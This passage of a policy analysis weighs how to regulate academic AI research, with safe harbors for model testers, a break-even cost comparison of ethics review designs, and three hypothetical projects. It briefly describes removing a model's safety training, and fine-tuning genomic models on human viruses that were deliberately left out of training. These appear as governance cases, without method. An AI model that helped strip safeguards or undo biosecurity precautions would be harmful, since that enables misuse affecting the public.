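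Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two "safe harbors": a legal one, promising not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and a technical one, promising not to close those researchers' accounts. Researchers could lose the protection if a later investigation found that they hadn't followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in support. OpenAI extended its existing protections to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

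In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then asked Congress to write such protection into law, because several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. They also wanted the Defense Department to pay people who report unsafe behavior in AI models, as well as those who find security flaws. They answered the objection that more testing might be dangerous by saying that it "does not entail additional safety risks", but the incidents of 2026 make that hard to accept. Their argument that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway is stronger.

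*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports both kinds of safe harbor but rejects blanket immunity, so researchers would have to show that they had followed set conditions. This seems right. A safe harbor would also help critics more than an exemption from catastrophic-risk law would, because it protects professors from the company whose model they are testing rather than from the state, as the exemption does.

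### A break-even calculation

The cost premise is easier to assess with numbers. The numbers here are illustrative, although $2,000 for a review is within the range that ethics boards report.

Suppose universities start 10,000 AI projects a year and a full review of each costs $2,000. The total is $20 million. Suppose also that review prevents one in five disasters, each of which would cost $1 billion. If *p* is the chance of such a disaster in a given year, the average yearly saving is

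0.2 × *p* × $1 billion.

This equals $20 million when *p* is 10 percent. Full review therefore pays for itself only if university AI projects would otherwise cause a billion-dollar disaster more than once a decade. Few people believe that, so on these numbers the cost premise is correct.

Now suppose every project goes through a $50 screening, and experts examine only the most worrying 1 percent, at $20,000 each. The screening costs $500,000 and the 100 expert reviews cost $2 million. If this system also prevents a fifth of disasters, it breaks even when the yearly probability of a disaster is 1.25 percent.

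| | Full review of every project | Screening, with expert review of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Break-even for a $1 billion loss | 10 percent, or once in 10 years | 1.25 percent, or once in 80 years |
| Break-even for a $100 billion loss | 0.1 percent, or once in 1,000 years | 0.0125 percent, or once in 8,000 years |

The size of the disaster matters even more than the type of review. An epidemic could plausibly cause a loss of $100 billion. American agencies usually value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so 10,000 deaths would reach that total. A loss that large could make even full review worthwhile.

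This reasoning can justify any amount of paperwork if the imagined disaster is large enough, so it is more useful to ask what full review adds to screening. If screening misses half of the disasters that full review would prevent, it stops only one in ten, and its break-even probability for a $1 billion loss rises to 2.5 percent a year. Full review would stop another one in ten for an extra $17.5 million, which is worth paying only if the yearly probability of the disaster is above 17.5 percent. For a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 0.175 percent. A legislator could reasonably start with screening and expand it if reviewers kept finding dangerous projects that the form had missed.

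The calculation also leaves out delay, which is probably the largest cost. If full review delayed every project by a month, and each month cost $5,000 in salaries and late results, the delay would cost $50 million a year. The break-even for a $1 billion loss would rise from 10 to 35 percent. If only the 100 projects sent to experts were delayed, by three months each, the delay would cost $1.5 million and the break-even would rise from 1.25 to 2 percent. Delay therefore weakens the case for full review much more than the case for screening.

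Other effects of review are harder to value in money. Review might lead a researcher to abandon a project that would have led to a vaccine or a better way to monitor AI models. It might also prevent smaller accidents, and incident reports would help other labs avoid the same mistake. The assumption that review prevents a fifth of disasters is a guess, because no existing review body has a record from which anyone could calculate the real share.

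### Five ways to write the rules

Legislators have several alternatives to the two extremes of exempting universities and treating them like large AI companies.

A status exemption, like New York's for academic research, is the simplest to apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies that spend more than a set amount on AI each year, which would also leave out universities without naming them. They argue that training compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is a good criticism of compute thresholds, but a spending threshold would also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

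Hazard-based rules would apply to anyone who does a dangerous kind of work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for biology that divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. Level 3 includes laboratory measurements of how readily human viruses spread or evade immunity, and level 4 covers similar data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus.

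Researchers using the most sensitive data would bring their code to a secure computing facility and could not take away the weights of a model trained there. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a virus causing a major outbreak. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes a broader version in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, and crossing one limits who can use a model or whether its weights can be public.

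Hazards are harder to define for general language models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that a model may acquire these properties during training, when they are hardest to detect. A rule that named only "dangerous capabilities" would leave a professor unsure what it covered.

For most research, the EU AI Act imposes duties only from release, which leaves researchers free to experiment in private. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) also recommends testing before release, but would concentrate on whether a model could help cause a pandemic or similar large-scale harm. This narrower focus would spare most labs the long list of duties in the European law.

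A conditional exemption would excuse a university from the company rules as long as it reviewed risky projects locally and reported serious incidents to the state. Few people, if any, seem to have proposed this exact combination. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is the closest model for the local review, and the safe harbors in *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly offer protection in return for good conduct. The main risk is that universities would treat the review as a formality. Bernstein and colleagues, who created Stanford's review, warn that compliance systems can become "ethical window dressing". A state could guard against this by auditing a few universities each year and withdrawing the exemption from any that ignored the conditions.

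Funders and computing centers could also attach conditions to what they provide. Bernstein and colleagues tied Stanford's review to grants because researchers are often looking for money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could make access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. But conditions do little good if applicants can satisfy them with trivial answers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society.

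### Three test projects

Three hypothetical projects show where each design would fail. In the first, a student modifies an open-weight language model; in the second, a genomics group trains a model that can work with human viruses; and in the third, a public consortium trains a large open model. In the table, each lab plans to publish its model's weights.

| Design | Student's language model | Genomics group's virus model | Consortium's large model |
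|---|---|---|---|
| Status exemption | No burden, but misses the removal of safeguards | Misses it | Misses it if the consortium is exempt |
| Hazard trigger | Little burden unless the model is dangerous | Catches it if the rule covers biological models | Catches it if tests can detect the danger |
| Duties at release | May burden a harmless upload | Catches publication, but not earlier theft | Catches it after most of the money is gone |
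| Conditional exemption | A short form | Catches it if reviewers know biosecurity | Weak if the consortium reviews itself |
| Funding or computing conditions | Misses work on the lab's own chips | Catches it only if the funder asks about models | Catches it before training |

Suppose the student adapts the language model to mark school essays. The project poses no catastrophic risk, but the EU AI Act treats some educational systems as high-risk. Once those rules take effect, the student could face duties meant for a company if a regulator decided that the upload was commercial. Under a hazard trigger or a conditional exemption, the student would answer a few questions and carry on.

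If the same student instead removes the model's safety training to study how refusals work, the danger depends on what the original model can do. Publishing the modified weights of a weak model would hardly matter, but if the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, someone should ask whether the student needs to publish them at all. A status exemption would let the student upload the weights without anyone asking. Conditions on public computing would too, because the student could do the work on a few chips the lab already owns.

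The genomics project is the most serious test, and researchers have already done something like it. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left viruses infecting people, animals and plants out of a genomic model's training data. Within a few weeks of the model's release, other scientists had trained it on such viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later did the same with Evo 2, which then became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't been trained on and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. In both cases, further training weakened the precaution of leaving the viruses out, though neither result means that either model could design a pandemic.

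A status exemption would leave this project without oversight, and so would any rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Even the Biosecurity Data Levels might not cover it, because they are meant for newly created data and the group could use virus sequences that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread, and that they would have to revise the levels if such data proved sufficient. The hazard rule would therefore need to cover what the model can do as well as its training data. A local committee could apply such a rule if it included someone who understood viruses, and it could suggest restricting access instead of stopping the work.

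The consortium's project might cost $140 million in computing alone. New York already exempts one such consortium, Empire AI. Under the July FRONTIER text, a consortium would have to report incidents, but it could spend several times that amount without reaching the $1 billion threshold for a yearly independent audit. If its duties began only at release, its managers would learn of a danger after they had spent the money and promised the public an open model, and they would be under great pressure to release it anyway.

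The managers of a supercomputer are in a much better position to act, because they could require a plan for security and outside testing before they approve a training run, and make release depend on the test results. These requirements would cost almost nothing compared with the run itself. They would not cover the genomics group, which might need only a few days on its own machines to train its model, so a legislature that chose this design would still need a hazard rule for small biological models.
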